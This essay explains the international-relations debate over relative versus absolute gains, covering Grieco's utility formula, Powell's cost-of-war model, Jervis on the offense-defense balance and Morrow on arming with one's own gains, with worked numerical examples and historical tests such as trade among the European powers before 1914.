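# When the Cost of War Makes States Care About Relative Gains, and What AI Could Change

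## The dispute over relative gains before 1991

Governments sometimes turn down agreements that would benefit their countries because a rival would benefit more. Scholars of international relations call this the problem of relative gains, and since the late 1970s they have argued over how common it is and what causes it. The dispute matters for artificial intelligence because AI could make wars cheaper to fight or shift the advantage between attackers and defenders. Either change might alter how willingly rival states trade and share technology.

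Suppose a trade agreement is worth 3 to state A and 1 to its rival, state B, and each gets nothing without it. B's *absolute gain* is what B gets from the deal, which is 1. B's *relative gain* is what B gets minus what A gets, which is -2. If B's leaders look only at the absolute gain, they will sign. But A might spend part of its 3 on its army and, some years later, use that army to take a province that B values at 5. B would then have done better to refuse, so leaders who foresee this have a reason to turn down a deal that benefits them. A *relative-gains concern* is this unwillingness to accept a beneficial deal because the partner would gain more.

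A promise from A to leave the province alone would not solve B's problem, because nobody could hold A to it. Political scientists call this condition *anarchy*, meaning that no authority above states can enforce agreements or stop attacks. The term does not mean chaos. Oye (1985) pointed out in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that states under anarchy have had arms control as well as arms races, and tariff truces as well as trade wars. However, they cannot guarantee that they will keep such agreements.

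Kenneth Waltz drew the pessimistic conclusion in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the founding text of structural realism, which explains what states do mainly by their position in an anarchic system. Waltz argued that states that feel insecure must ask who will gain more from a deal, not just whether both sides will gain, because the side that gains more may use the difference to damage the other. His argument implies that a state that felt safe enough could presumably stop asking who gains more, but he did not work out how safe it would have to be.

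### Repeated dealing as a remedy for cheating

The main reply to the realists came from scholars who accepted anarchy but thought states could still cooperate. They worked mostly with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, for example by keeping or breaking an agreement. Miller (2025) gives typical payoffs in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, a teaching note on the dispute. If both keep the agreement, each loses 1. If both break it, each loses 5. If only one breaks it, the breaker loses nothing and the other loses 10. Each player therefore does better by breaking the agreement, whatever the other does. A player who breaks it loses 0 instead of 1 if the other keeps it, and 5 instead of 10 if the other breaks it. So both break it and each loses 5, although each would have lost only 1 if both had kept it.

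That result holds for a single round. In *Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane argued that states mostly deal with each other repeatedly, and that this changes which choice serves them best. A state that cheats today can end up worse off because of its later dealings, an effect Axelrod called the *shadow of the future*. Axelrod (2000) later illustrated it with Tit for Tat, a strategy that cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. But if the players knew which round was the last, each would defect in it, having no later cooperation to protect, and then in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

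Whether a state should cooperate with a Tit for Tat player depends on how much it values future payoffs. Let *w*, a fraction between 0 and 1, be the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. With the payoffs above, a state that always cooperates loses 1 in every round, while a state that always defects loses 0 in the first round and 5 in every later round. Cooperation does better when 1/(1 − *w*) < 5*w*/(1 − *w*), which simplifies to *w* > 0.2. A state that gives the next round even a quarter of the weight of the present one should therefore keep the agreement.

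Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) had already made the related case for international regimes, the standing rules and organizations through which governments deal with one another. Regimes can make it easier for states to see who is complying and to reciprocate. According to Fearon's summary in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, cooperation theorists also held that trade, finance, arms control and the environment may each have a different strategic structure, which affects the prospects for cooperation.

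All of this assumes that both players will survive to the next round. Miller objects that the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma once either player can destroy the other. A threat to retaliate later does not deter an attack if the victim will not survive to carry it out.

### Grieco's gap

Joseph Grieco thought the cooperation theorists had misread the realists. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), he argued that they had understood one way anarchy discourages cooperation, the fear of cheating, but had missed another, the fear that a partner will gain more. In the deal above, A could honor every clause and still gain 3 to B's 1, and better enforcement would not change that. A long shadow of the future may even make the problem worse, since ten years of faithful compliance would leave A with 30 and B with 10.

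Grieco put the idea into a formula for a state's utility, meaning how much the state values an outcome overall:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's payoff, and k is the state's sensitivity to the gap between the two payoffs. A state with k = 0 would care only about absolute gains. Grieco held that k is always above 0, even between allies, but he expected it to be larger between long-standing adversaries and where a state can readily turn the gains into power.

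For state B in the opening example, V is 1 and W is 3, so U = 1 − 2k, and B accepts the deal only if k is below one half. Doubling both payoffs, to 6 and 2, leaves that threshold unchanged because the gap doubles along with B's payoff. Dividing the original total more evenly raises the threshold. If A hands over half a unit, so that the split is 2.5 and 1.5, B accepts at any k below 1.5. A state with Grieco's preferences will therefore haggle over the division even when the absolute gain is large.

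The formula also implies that cheating is harder to deter when states care about gaps. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a state that cheats a trusting partner loses 0 while the partner loses 10, and a state with k equal to one half counts that gap of 10 as a bonus worth 5. By the same calculation as before, *w*, the weight the state gives the future, must now reach 0.6 instead of 0.2 before repeated dealing deters it from cheating.

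Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, raised two objections to the formula as a statement of the realist view. The first is that it does not match Grieco's prose, which said that a state will decline, leave or sharply limit its commitment to an arrangement if it expects its partners to gain more. If a deal is worth 25 to one state and 60 to the other, the first state refuses under the prose rule. Under the formula, with k at 0.7, its utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is above zero, so it accepts. The second objection seems more serious. Grieco compared the partners with each other and left out what would happen if there were no deal. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gets far more out of it. For example, if B has k equal to 1, it values the split of 3 and 1 at −1, but it should still accept if both states would otherwise lose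 5 each.

The claim that k is always positive also does not fit every case. Ten years before Grieco's article, Jervis (1978) observed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that after Hitler's rise, Britain and France each felt safer when the other armed. Anyone who replies that the two were comparing themselves with Germany, not with each other, concedes that a state's view of a partner's gain depends on what the partner could do with it, and to whom.

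### Offense, defense and the cost of war

Robert Jervis had approached the same problem by asking which circumstances make the security dilemma severe and which make it mild. In a security dilemma, many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe, so two states that both want to be left alone may end up arming against each other. Jervis argued that much depends on how badly a state would suffer if it cooperated and the other side took advantage. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see. This question was central to the American debate over a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had a wide enough margin of safety to survive even if the Soviet Union pulled ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe.

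That margin depends in part on the *offense-defense balance*, which is how far technology, geography and doctrine favor the attacker at given force levels. Jervis says offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He separated two questions. The first is whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defense to offset a dollar that the other side spends on forces for attack. The second is whether it is better to strike or to wait, with the forces both sides already have. The answer to the first mostly governs arms races, and the answer to the second governs how dangerous a crisis is.

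The question about money bears directly on unequal deals. Suppose that A spends its whole gain of 3 on forces for attack. If B can offset each dollar of offense with 30 cents of defense, it needs 0.9 to restore its security, and it has earned 1. B can sign the lopsided deal and still come out slightly ahead. If instead each dollar of offense takes a full dollar of defense to offset, B needs 3 and is short by 2. B's preferences are the same in both cases, and so is the deal. (The sum assumes that B knows where A's money is going and has time to respond.)

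Jervis also expected the balance to affect the cost of war. When attackers have the advantage, he argued, wars tend to be quick and decisive, with low costs and high benefits for the winner, so states keep large forces and react strongly to any increase in the other side's. When defenders have the advantage, wars tend to become stalemates that a state can win only at enormous cost, and small states can hold off large ones. Leaders' beliefs about the balance may matter more than the actual balance. Bismarck's short, low-cost victories persuaded European governments that attacking would work again, and in 1914 they rushed at each other on that assumption, but trenches and machine guns gave defenders the advantage. Jervis thought that if the governments had known how strong the defense was, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead.

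The *cost of war*, which later models write as *c*, is what a state expects to lose by fighting, win or lose. It includes casualties and wrecked equipment, but Jervis also listed allies who desert, neutrals who join the other side, unrest at home, and postwar settlements that take away the winner's prize, as happened to Japan in 1895. Force is *usable* when its expected benefit exceeds its cost, which makes a threat to use it credible. Suppose a province is worth 10 to a state that has an even chance of taking it by war, so the expected benefit is 5. If fighting costs 3, force is usable and the neighbor has reason to worry. If fighting costs 6, force is not usable and a threat to invade is probably a bluff.

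The offense-defense balance and the cost of war often move together, but they are separate. If two states can devastate each other and neither can protect itself, an attack may be easy to launch but not worth the destruction that would follow. A high cost of war also does not guarantee cooperation. Jervis warned that when both sides dread a breakdown above all, each has an incentive to look committed so that the other backs down.

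Jervis wrote that if states cannot conquer each other, anarchy no longer forces them to put self-preservation first. He also saw that a state may gain nothing from a lead in arms if it cannot turn the lead into a political advantage such as territory. He argued that a state should welcome even a benefit that goes entirely to its partner, because the benefit makes the partner more likely to cooperate. He came close to the whole argument over relative gains in a footnote, where he added that this holds only if the benefit does not increase the partner's power so much that the partner becomes a greater menace later. Jervis did not build a model of this condition, which concerns what later writers on the problem would treat as *conversion*, the degree to which an economic or technical lead improves a state's chance of winning a war.

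### A dispute about preferences

By the end of the 1980s, realists and their critics disagreed about why states cooperate or fail to, mainly because they made different assumptions about what states want. An unequal deal can go through if states care about absolute gains, but may fail if they care about the gap between their gains. Robert Powell, a political scientist at Berkeley, thought this way of arguing could not settle the dispute. Economists assume that every firm maximizes profit, whether it is a monopoly or one of a thousand competitors, and explain differences in prices by differences in markets. Realists and their critics instead placed states in much the same situation and explained differences in behavior by assuming different preferences.

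If B refuses the deal, a follower of Grieco can say that k was above one half, and if B signs, that k was below one half. The formula fits either result unless someone can measure k in advance, without looking at what B did. Grieco's remarks about when k should be large were sensible and pointed to the things that Jervis had described, but he asserted them alongside the formula and did not derive them from anything. The formula does not show how much k should fall if war becomes twice as expensive.

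Powell did not deny that states sometimes behave as Grieco described. In *Anarchy in international relations theory* (1994), he allowed that Grieco's formula could be read as a reduced form, a summary of the results of a fuller model that explains why states worry about gaps in gains. He doubted that Grieco read it that way, since Grieco seemed to be claiming that every state's utility must contain a term for relative gains. Powell wrote that this may be true in a particular model but is not true in all models. His own 1991 model, which Grieco later criticized in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, gave states a single aim and varied the cost of using force. Neither side had been able to predict when a state that accepts an unequal deal today would refuse the same deal tomorrow.

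## Powell's 1991 model: concern that depends on the cost of force

To predict when a state will change its mind about an unequal deal, a theory needs a factor that changes. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) varied the constraints that states face and kept their aims fixed. He built a simple game-theoretic model, in which each player's best choice can depend on what the other will do. He used it to link changes in the constraints to changes in how states behave, whether they can cooperate, and how much they worry about relative gains.

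The most important constraint in Powell's argument is the cost of using force. If that cost is low enough to make fighting worthwhile, and a state can turn new wealth into a better chance of winning, then a state that gains less from a deal has reason to fear the state that gains more. Cooperation on unequal terms breaks down, even though neither state minds the other's prosperity for its own sake. If fighting costs more than a victor could hope to get back, neither state can profit from using a lead in wealth to attack, and they can cooperate on the same unequal terms.

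On this view, the two schools had been describing different situations. Neoliberal institutionalism, the school of Keohane and Axelrod, fits states that cannot profitably fight each other, while structural realism fits states that can. Powell wrote that many of the differences between the schools appear as special cases of his model.

In *Interests, Power, Knowledge*, a survey of research on international regimes, Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (1996) describe the usual contrast between institutionalists and realists in terms of envy. Institutionalists assume that states feel no envy, while realists assume that states care about what their competitors receive. Powell's states feel no envy either, but they can still have a good reason to refuse a deal that would benefit them.

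### An example in numbers

The following example illustrates the argument. It is not Powell's own game, and its numbers are arbitrary.

States A and B are considering the trade agreement from the start of the previous section, which is worth 3 to A and 1 to B. Without it, neither gains anything. Each state also holds half of a region, worth 5, and would like to own the whole region, worth 10. B first decides whether to sign (A always wants to). If B signs, both states collect their gains. A then decides whether to attack. If A attacks, the winner takes the whole region, and each side bears the cost of war, *c*, whether it wins or loses.

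Without the deal the two states are evenly matched, so A would win a war with probability 1/2. The deal can change those odds because A can spend its gains on weapons. Game Theory 101's *The Relative Gains Problem*, a short teaching summary, describes the choice as one between military technology and things that people want for themselves, such as schools, parks and health care. Later models let states make that choice. This example skips it and assumes that every unit by which A's gain exceeds B's adds a fixed amount, *s*, to A's chance of winning. The number *s* measures conversion. If Δ (delta) is the gap between the two gains, then

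A's chance of winning = 1/2 + *s*Δ

With *s* at 0.1 and a gap of 2, A wins with probability 0.7.

To work out what B should do, start with A's decision at the end. If A leaves B alone, it keeps its half of the region, worth 5. If A attacks, it has a 0.7 chance of a region worth 10, and it pays *c*, so it can expect 7 − *c*. Attacking therefore pays only if *c* is below 2. More generally, with *V* for the value of the whole region, attacking pays when *V*(1/2 + *s*Δ) − *c* is greater than *V*/2, which simplifies to

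*c* < *Vs*Δ

If war costs 3, an attack would bring A only 4, so A stays at peace. B then has 6 if it signs the deal, its original 5 plus a gain of 1, and only 5 if it refuses. B therefore signs, and the fact that A gains three times as much doesn't affect its decision.

If war costs 1 and B accepts the deal, an attack would bring A 6, so A attacks. B then gets 1 from the deal and a 0.3 chance of winning a region worth 10, minus the cost of the war, which comes to 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. If B refuses the deal, the odds stay even and an attack would bring A only 4. A then leaves B alone and B keeps 5, so B refuses.

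The table gives these two cases and three more. The columns for A show only what A can expect from the region, because A has already collected its 3 by the time it decides.

| Conversion (*s*) | Cost of war (*c*) | A's chance of winning | A's payoff from attacking | A's payoff from peace | B's total if it signs | B's total if it refuses | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.7 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | signs |
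| 0.1 | 1 | 0.7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 5 | refuses |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.9 | 6 | 5 | −1 | 5 | refuses |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.9 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | signs |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | signs |

Doubling conversion, *s*, from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the threshold *Vs*Δ from 2 to 4. A war cost of 3, which was enough to protect B before, is now too low. If war costs 5, B can sign again. If *s* is zero, the two states stay evenly matched however rich A becomes, so the threshold is zero and A will not attack as long as war costs anything.

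### How unequal a deal B can accept

The same condition gives the largest gap that B can accept without inviting an attack, which is *c*/(*Vs*). With *V* at 10 and *s* at 0.1, this limit equals *c*, so B can safely accept a gap of 3 when war costs 3, but only a gap of 1 when war costs 1. Doubling the cost of war doubles the limit, a prediction that Grieco's formula could not give.

The value of what A could seize matters as much as conversion does. If the region were worth 2 instead of 10, the threshold would be 0.4, and a war costing 1 would deter A. Two neighbors with little to take from each other can therefore ignore the gap between their gains even if war costs fairly little. This helps explain why friendly states worry less, but it cannot explain why Britain and France each felt safer in the 1930s when the other armed. To explain that, the model would need a third state representing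 Germany.

Grieco's view that states worry more where gains readily turn into power amounts to a claim about *s*. According to Hasenclever and colleagues, he expected states to care little about gaps in gains when one state is so much stronger than the other that no conceivable gap could change their relative positions. In the example, *s* would then be close to zero.

He also expected states whose power is shrinking to be more sensitive than rising ones, which follows from the same arithmetic. Suppose B has weakened, so that A would win a war with probability 0.6 even without a deal, but each side still holds half the region, worth 5. Let war cost 2.5. Without the deal, an attack would bring A only 3.5, so B is safe. With the deal, A's chance of winning rises to 0.8 and an attack brings 5.5, so A attacks. If B had started out as strong as A, an attack after the same deal would have brought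 A only 4.5, and B could have signed. A given gap is more dangerous to a declining state because it still holds more than it could expect to keep in a war.

The example uses one number for the cost of war, but the threshold depends only on the cost to A. Suppose war would cost A 1 and B 6. A still attacks, as it did when war cost each side 1, and B now expects 1 + 3 − 6 = −2. If war would cost A 3 and B nothing, B can sign safely. So B needs to estimate how costly war would look to A's leaders, which is harder than estimating its own costs.

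B's absolute gain still matters when B expects a war. Suppose a deal is worth 6 to A and 4 to B, and war costs 1. The gap is again 2, and A will again attack. But B now expects 4 + 3 − 1 = 6, which is better than the 5 it gets by refusing, so it signs a deal that it knows will lead to war. More generally, a large enough gain of its own can compensate B for a danger that comes with the deal. Grieco's formula also allows for this.

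### The promise that A cannot make

When war costs 1, B's refusal to sign the deal hurts both states, and it hurts A more. With the deal and peace, A would have had 8 and B would have had 6. Without the deal, each has 5. Before B signs, A would gladly promise never to attack, and B would sign if it believed the promise. But B knows that once the gains arrive, A can expect 6 from war and 5 from peace. A loses 3 because it cannot bind itself to keep the promise.

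An attack would improve A's position by only 1, so anything that reduced A's payoff from attacking by more than 1 would save the deal. A court that could punish A would do this, as would an ally willing to fight for B or assets that A would lose by attacking. So anarchy alone cannot explain why B refuses. There is no authority above A and B in any row of the table, yet B signs in three of the five. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* similarly criticizes realist arguments for using a constant to explain something that varies.

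Fearon later described the relative-gains problem as a commitment problem, in which states cannot commit themselves not to use the gains from an agreement to extract more from each other later. He cited Powell's article among the formal studies of this kind of problem. Fearon grouped the problem with the prisoner's dilemma but thought that Tit for Tat might not solve it, because a deal that shifts power may leave the victim too weak to retaliate. He saw the same difficulty in civil war settlements, where a faction that gains power may need to break the agreement only once to eliminate its opponents or permanently weaken them.

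A longer shadow of the future can also lead A to attack. Suppose the region yields 1 a year indefinitely, and the states value a payoff next year at 0.9 of the same payoff today. The region is then worth 10. If the states become more patient and use 0.95, it is worth 20, and each half is worth 10. The deal still brings one-off gains of 3 and 1, and war still costs 3. A now expects 14 − 3 = 11 from attacking and 10 from peace, so it attacks, although it would have stayed at peace at 0.9. Patience makes conquest more attractive here because A bears the cost of war only once, while victory gives it the region permanently.

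A may be able to exploit its lead just by threatening to fight. When war costs 1, B can expect only 2 from fighting over the region, so it would rather hand over as much as 3 of its 5 than fight. A will not accept less than an extra 1, because it could get that much by fighting. Counting its gain from the deal, B ends up with between 3 and 5, which is never more than the 5 it could have had by refusing the deal. When war costs 3, B can ignore the threat, because A would lose by carrying it out. A long peace is therefore weak evidence that relative gains do not matter, since the weaker state may have been making concessions to avoid war.

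So far B could only accept or reject the deal. If the two states can change its terms, they may be able to cooperate even when the cost of war is low. When that cost is 1, B can safely accept a gap of 1, so A could give B half a unit, leaving A with a gain of 2.5 and B with 1.5. An attack would then bring A exactly 5, which it already has. A would end up with 7.5 and B with 6.5, and both would be better off than without a deal. Hasenclever and colleagues note that states regularly offer side payments or other concessions to partners who would otherwise fall behind.

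For Fearon, this means that a relative-gains problem blocks agreement only if the states also cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves the balance of bargaining power. He complained that those who stressed relative gains had not explained when such a division would be impossible. One possibility is that the states cannot agree on terms because each is holding out for a better share. In that case, the relative-gains problem blocks agreement only because there is also a bargaining problem.

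The other possibility he raised is that states dislike risk and do not know how the gains will turn out. Suppose a joint project will bring a gain of 4 to one of the two states and nothing to the other, and neither knows in advance which will gain. If war costs 1 and *s* is 0.1, the state that gains will win a war with probability 0.9, so it will attack. It can expect 12 in total, and the other 0. The average is 6, which is better than the 5 each has without the project, but a cautious government may well prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 12 or 0. Splitting the expected gain equally does not help, because it is already split equally. If war costs 5, however, the state that gains has no reason to attack. The totals are then 9 and 5, so even the unlucky state does no worse than without the project.

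Fearon's condition limits what follows from Powell's argument. When the cost of war is low, fewer divisions of the gains are safe, but some still are. If the total gain is 4 and *s* is 0.1, any division is safe once war costs 4 or more. At a cost of 1, neither state can safely take more than 2.5, and as the cost approaches zero, only an equal split remains safe. When states can divide the gains as they like, a fall in the cost of war should first make agreements more equal. It should lead to refusals only where the gains are hard to divide, uncertain or hard to transfer.

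### Preferences and constraints

Throughout the example, each state wants only the largest total for itself. A's gain is not part of B's payoff and matters to B only because of what A could do with it. Any part of the region that A wins, B loses, but that is because they can't both hold the same land, and it would be true however generous the two governments were.

To see how this concern differs from envy, suppose B can destroy one unit of A's gain, at no profit to itself, so that the deal becomes worth 2 to A and 1 to B. If war costs 3, B has no reason to do this, because it ends up with 6 either way. A state with Grieco's utility function would want to do it whatever war costs, because it dislikes the gap itself. If war costs 1, B does have a reason, because destroying the unit narrows the gap to 1, A no longer attacks, and B's total rises from 3 to 6. B would give up almost 3 units for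 the chance. It would be protecting its half of the region, though this might look like spite from the outside.

In his 1994 essay, Powell distinguished preferences over outcomes from preferences over actions. B always prefers a higher total to a lower one, so its ranking of outcomes is the same in every row of the table. But its ranking of actions changes with the cost of war. It prefers to sign when war costs 3 and to refuse when war costs 1. Someone who sees only these choices might conclude that B's ranking of outcomes has changed.

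He suggested that the two kinds of preference had become confused partly because Jervis and Keohane worked mainly with the prisoner's dilemma. In a single round of that game, defecting is always the better choice, so anyone who knows which outcomes a player prefers also knows what the player will do. The distinction matters when a player's best choice depends on what others will do, as B's choice depends on whether A will attack.

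Powell also warned against pushing the distinction too far, because an outcome in one game may be a policy choice in a larger one. In the example, B's signature is an outcome if the analysis covers only the trade talks, but a policy choice if it also covers a possible war. An analyst who models only the talks has to represent B's fear of war some other way, most naturally by including a dislike of A's gain in B's utility function.

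This is how a formula like Grieco's could be a reduced form of a fuller model. A small change to the example shows how it would work. Suppose B does not know what a war would cost when it decides whether to sign. It thinks that any cost between 0 and 4 is equally likely, and A will learn the true cost before deciding whether to attack. Keep B's gain at 1 and *s* at 0.1, and let the gap Δ be anything from 0 to 4. A attacks if *c* turns out to be below Δ, which happens with probability Δ/4. An attack costs B an expected Δ in territory, and on average Δ/2 in the cost of the war itself. Multiplying the chance of an attack by this loss and subtracting the result from B's gain gives the value to B of signing instead of refusing:

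1 − 0.375Δ²

B does not care about A's gain, yet the deal is worth less to B as A's lead grows. With a gap of 2, the deal is worth −0.5 to B, so B refuses. Grieco's formula gives the same result if *k*, the weight on the gap, is 0.75. The penalty grows in proportion to the gap in Grieco's formula and with the square of the gap here, but an observer who saw only a few decisions could hardly tell the two apart.

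If the cost of war doubles, so that B thinks any cost between 0 and 8 is equally likely, the penalty halves. The deal with a gap of 2 is then worth 0.25 to B, so B signs. The matching *k* falls to 0.375. If B were sure that war would cost more than 2, this deal would carry no penalty and *k* would be zero. An analyst who had estimated *k* at 0.75 before the change and treated it as fixed would have predicted that B would refuse.

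This is the practical objection to including a concern for relative gains in states' preferences. Such a term may summarize behavior well enough while the cost of war, conversion and the stakes stay the same, but it will mislead when one of them changes, which is often when a prediction would be most useful. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* reads Powell's 1994 essay as charging that both schools had mistaken effects for causes. A state's concern for relative gains depends on its security environment, including the offense-defense balance, so the strength of that concern itself needs explaining.

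As Hasenclever and colleagues describe Grieco's position, states fear invasion, but they also fear that a partner will use its lead to drive harder bargains, on the same issue or on others, until the weaker side has little freedom of choice. A high cost of war does not protect a state from this kind of pressure. A government that could never profit from invading its neighbor might still be able to cut off the neighbor's credit or fuel. The logic of the example would still apply, with the cost of applying economic pressure in place of *c*, but that cost could be low when the cost of war is high.

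The two accounts disagree most clearly about states for which war has become far too expensive. If only the cost of force matters, these states should accept unequal deals that benefit them, but if *k* is always above zero, some should still refuse. A good test would be whether a state turns down a profitable offer it has no hope of improving, or pays to make its partner poorer, when neither side could gain from war or economic pressure. Hard bargaining would not settle the question, because B would rather have 1.5 than 1 whether or not it cares about A's gains. Fearon noted that scholars sometimes confuse bargaining problems with relative-gains problems.

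## Objections and historical tests in the 1990s

Grieco believed he already had a case in which states turned down beneficial terms although nobody expected a war. In his 1990 book *Cooperation among Nations*, he studied the Tokyo Round, the world trade talks of 1973 to 1979, which produced six codes on trade barriers other than tariffs. Most of the main participants were military allies whose economies depended on each other, so Grieco thought the case should favor his opponents.

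Hasenclever and colleagues describe the results in *Interests, Power, Knowledge*. The codes on government purchasing and technical barriers failed in the 1980s because members of the European Community feared losing ground to the United States and Japan in critical technologies. The Europeans stood to gain from both codes, but less than their competitors did. The results for the other four codes were more or less consistent with either school. The subsidies code, for example, collapsed once the Community decided that it brought no benefit.

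If the cost of force were all that mattered, the two codes should have worked, since no European government was preparing for war with Washington or Tokyo. But the Europeans may have worried about their own future losses. A country that opens its public contracts to a stronger foreign industry gets cheaper goods at first but may lose its own industry later. If the goods are worth 1 and it loses an industry worth 2, it ends up 1 worse off and should refuse the deal no matter how much its partner gains. Grieco's reading holds only if the Europeans expected a net gain over the whole period.

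### The exchange of 1993

Grieco, Powell and Duncan Snidal argued over the new models in the *American Political Science Review* in 1993. Grieco called Powell's model constructive but objected that it ignored other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. He discusses two candidates in his other writings. One is the fear of harder bargaining mentioned earlier, which later models treat separately from war. The other is that friendly states may not stay friendly, because new leaders come to power and values shift, so a state may watch the gains even of countries it trusts.

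Powell's model can account for the second fear. In the last section's example, B could safely accept a deal worth 3 to A and 1 to B when war cost 3. Suppose B thinks the cost might fall to 1 after the gains have come in. If B accepts the deal, it ends up with 6 if the cost stays high and 3 if the cost falls and A attacks. If B refuses, it gets 5 for certain. B should therefore refuse a profitable deal if it puts the chance of a fall above one in three, even though nobody could gain from war at the time.

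This answer makes the theory harder to test. Today's cost of war no longer determines what a state should do, and nobody can observe what leaders expect the cost to be in twenty years. An analyst who can choose those expectations after the fact can explain any refusal to cooperate, just as a follower of Grieco could by choosing *k*.

Powell replied by discussing what scholars gain from different assumptions about preferences and constraints. If a model leaves out a source of concern about relative gains, his approach is to add a constraint, such as a partner's ability to cut off credit. Grieco's objection is therefore stronger against the claim that the cost of force explains everything than against Powell's method. Powell and Snidal both presented their work as steps toward a more context-sensitive theory that would draw on both schools.

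### Arming with one's own gains

James Morrow thought the argument for refusing trade overlooked B's simpler option of spending its own gains on defense. Morrow (1997), in *When Do "Relative Gains" Impede Trade?*, concluded that a state is better off with trade as long as it does not have to spend its whole gain on the military.

Suppose A gains 3 and B gains 1. If A spends a tenth of its gain on arms and B must match that spending dollar for dollar, B spends 0.3 and keeps 0.7. B loses overall only if A spends more than a third of its gain on arms. If A spends only a twentieth, its gain would have to be twenty times B's for matching to use up B's entire gain. Morrow concluded that concern about relative gains should not block trade even between rivals, unless states spend a large fraction of their gains on their armed forces or the gains are divided extremely unequally.

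Mastanduno (1998), in *Economics and Security in Statecraft and Scholarship*, notes that the major combatants in World War II devoted up to half of their national product to the war. If A put half of its gain into arms, it could cancel B's benefit with a gain only twice as large as B's.

However, A has to give up whatever it spends on arms, which the last section's example ignored. To account for this, suppose that each unit by which one side outspends the other on arms adds 0.2 to its chance of winning the region worth 10, and that each side loses 1.5 by fighting. B puts 0.75 of its gain into arms. If A then puts all 3 of its own gain into arms and attacks, it wins with probability 0.95, for an expected 9.5 − 1.5 = 8. A would also have 5 + 3 = 8 if it kept its half of the region and spent nothing on arms, so it has no reason to attack. B keeps 0.25 of its gain and is slightly better off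 than if it had refused.

In the earlier version, with the same 0.2, war had to cost 4 before B could sign this deal. Being able to arm lowers that to 1.5. War still has to be costly, because if it cost less than 1, A would attack even if B spent its whole gain on arms. B also has to limit its arms spending. If war costs 1.5, spending more than 0.75 would make it profitable for B to attack an unarmed A, which brings back Jervis's security dilemma.

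Morrow's argument is therefore strongest for trade in ordinary goods, whose benefits arrive slowly and reach the army through taxes and budgets that the other side can watch. It is weaker when the traded item is itself a weapon or a technique for making one, because B may have no time to respond and may be unable to use its own smaller gain to offset A's.

Trade can also change how much states want to arm. *Trading with the Enemy* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos 2017) modeled two countries in conflict over productive resources. In the model, trade reduced each country's incentive to arm for any given level of arms on the other side. If the two began with a similar enough mix of resources, they spent less on the conflict and also got the usual benefits of trade. If their mixes differed too much, trade could lead one country to arm more, and trade was then no longer guaranteed to be an improvement.

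### Trade among the European powers before 1914

The great powers before the First World War nearly met the conditions under which Powell's argument predicts concern about relative gains. Their governments thought a state might gain by starting a war, and national wealth mattered in war because a large industrial economy could supply a large army. If these two conditions were enough to cause this concern, rivals should have avoided trade that enriched the other side more.

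Britain and Germany traded heavily before World War I. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *The end of Pax Britannica*, exports reached their prewar peak as a share of world output in 1913, and the two countries were each other's largest trading partner when they went to war. That overstates Germany's share of British trade, since Britain bought more from the United States, but Germany was one of Britain's main partners. Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, examined British trade with Germany in this period and American trade with Japan before World War II. He concluded that relative economic gains are not very important when there are several great powers.

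The volume of trade does not show how the two sides divided the benefits. If Britain gained as much from German trade as Germany did, then by Powell's argument Britain had no reason to stop trading. But it seems unlikely that every pair of rivals divided the benefits so evenly, and governments could hardly have measured the benefits well enough to be sure. The case still counts against the simple version of the theory, in which states refuse unequal deals whenever the cost of war is low.

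Leaders did misjudge the cost of war, but this is not a good defense because they underestimated it. As the earlier discussion of Jervis described, European governments expected attacks to succeed quickly. If they expected a less costly war, they should have worried more about each other's gains.

The same mistake may help the theory in another way. A government that expects a war to last a few months will care more about the soldiers and guns its rival has on the first day than about the rival's ability to pay for a fourth year of fighting. In the model's terms, it expects conversion to be low. This seems a reasonable explanation for why ordinary trade looked harmless on the eve of the war, but it works less well for the decades before, because Germany had plenty of time to turn the profits of trade in 1900 into ships and guns by 1914.

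A better defense starts from the number of countries involved. Snidal had argued that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, and in 1993 he offered a further proof that this result did not depend on the assumptions Grieco disputed. The number of states also affects how costly war must be to keep a state safe. Suppose B and a third state, C, could each make the same deal with A, which brings A 3 and its partner 1. If B signs, it falls 2 behind A and moves 1 ahead of C. If B refuses, A makes the deal with C, and B ends up 3 behind A and 1 behind C. Refusing makes B less secure, because at the conversion rate used for most of the last section, B is safe from A at a war cost of 2 if it signs but needs a cost of 3 if it refuses.

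Liberman argued that when alliances can shift, a state probably does not make itself safer by cutting back its trade with one country. He also thought that the countries most threatening to each other were unlikely to gain very unequally from trade, and that an economic quarrel could make a rival more threatening.

This defense holds well where rivals can turn to other partners, and it probably explains much of the British case. It is weakest for the years just before 1914, when the powers had formed two fairly firm blocs. Mastanduno notes that statesmen between the wars kept their alliances flexible partly because they believed rigid ones had helped cause the First World War. The defense also changes Powell's conclusion, because a low cost of war now predicts refusal only if the partner has few alternatives.

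Governments before 1914 cared about who benefited from trade. *The Fraying Bonds of Peace* (Cambridge University Press, 2026) describes how Britain and France used economic ties to increase their influence, while Germany remained vulnerable to financial shocks despite its industrial growth. Italy, Austria-Hungary and Russia could not secure their vital interests by economic means. From 1911 the states on the losing side turned increasingly to military force. This response to economic weakness is closer to the military preparation Morrow would expect than to a refusal to trade.

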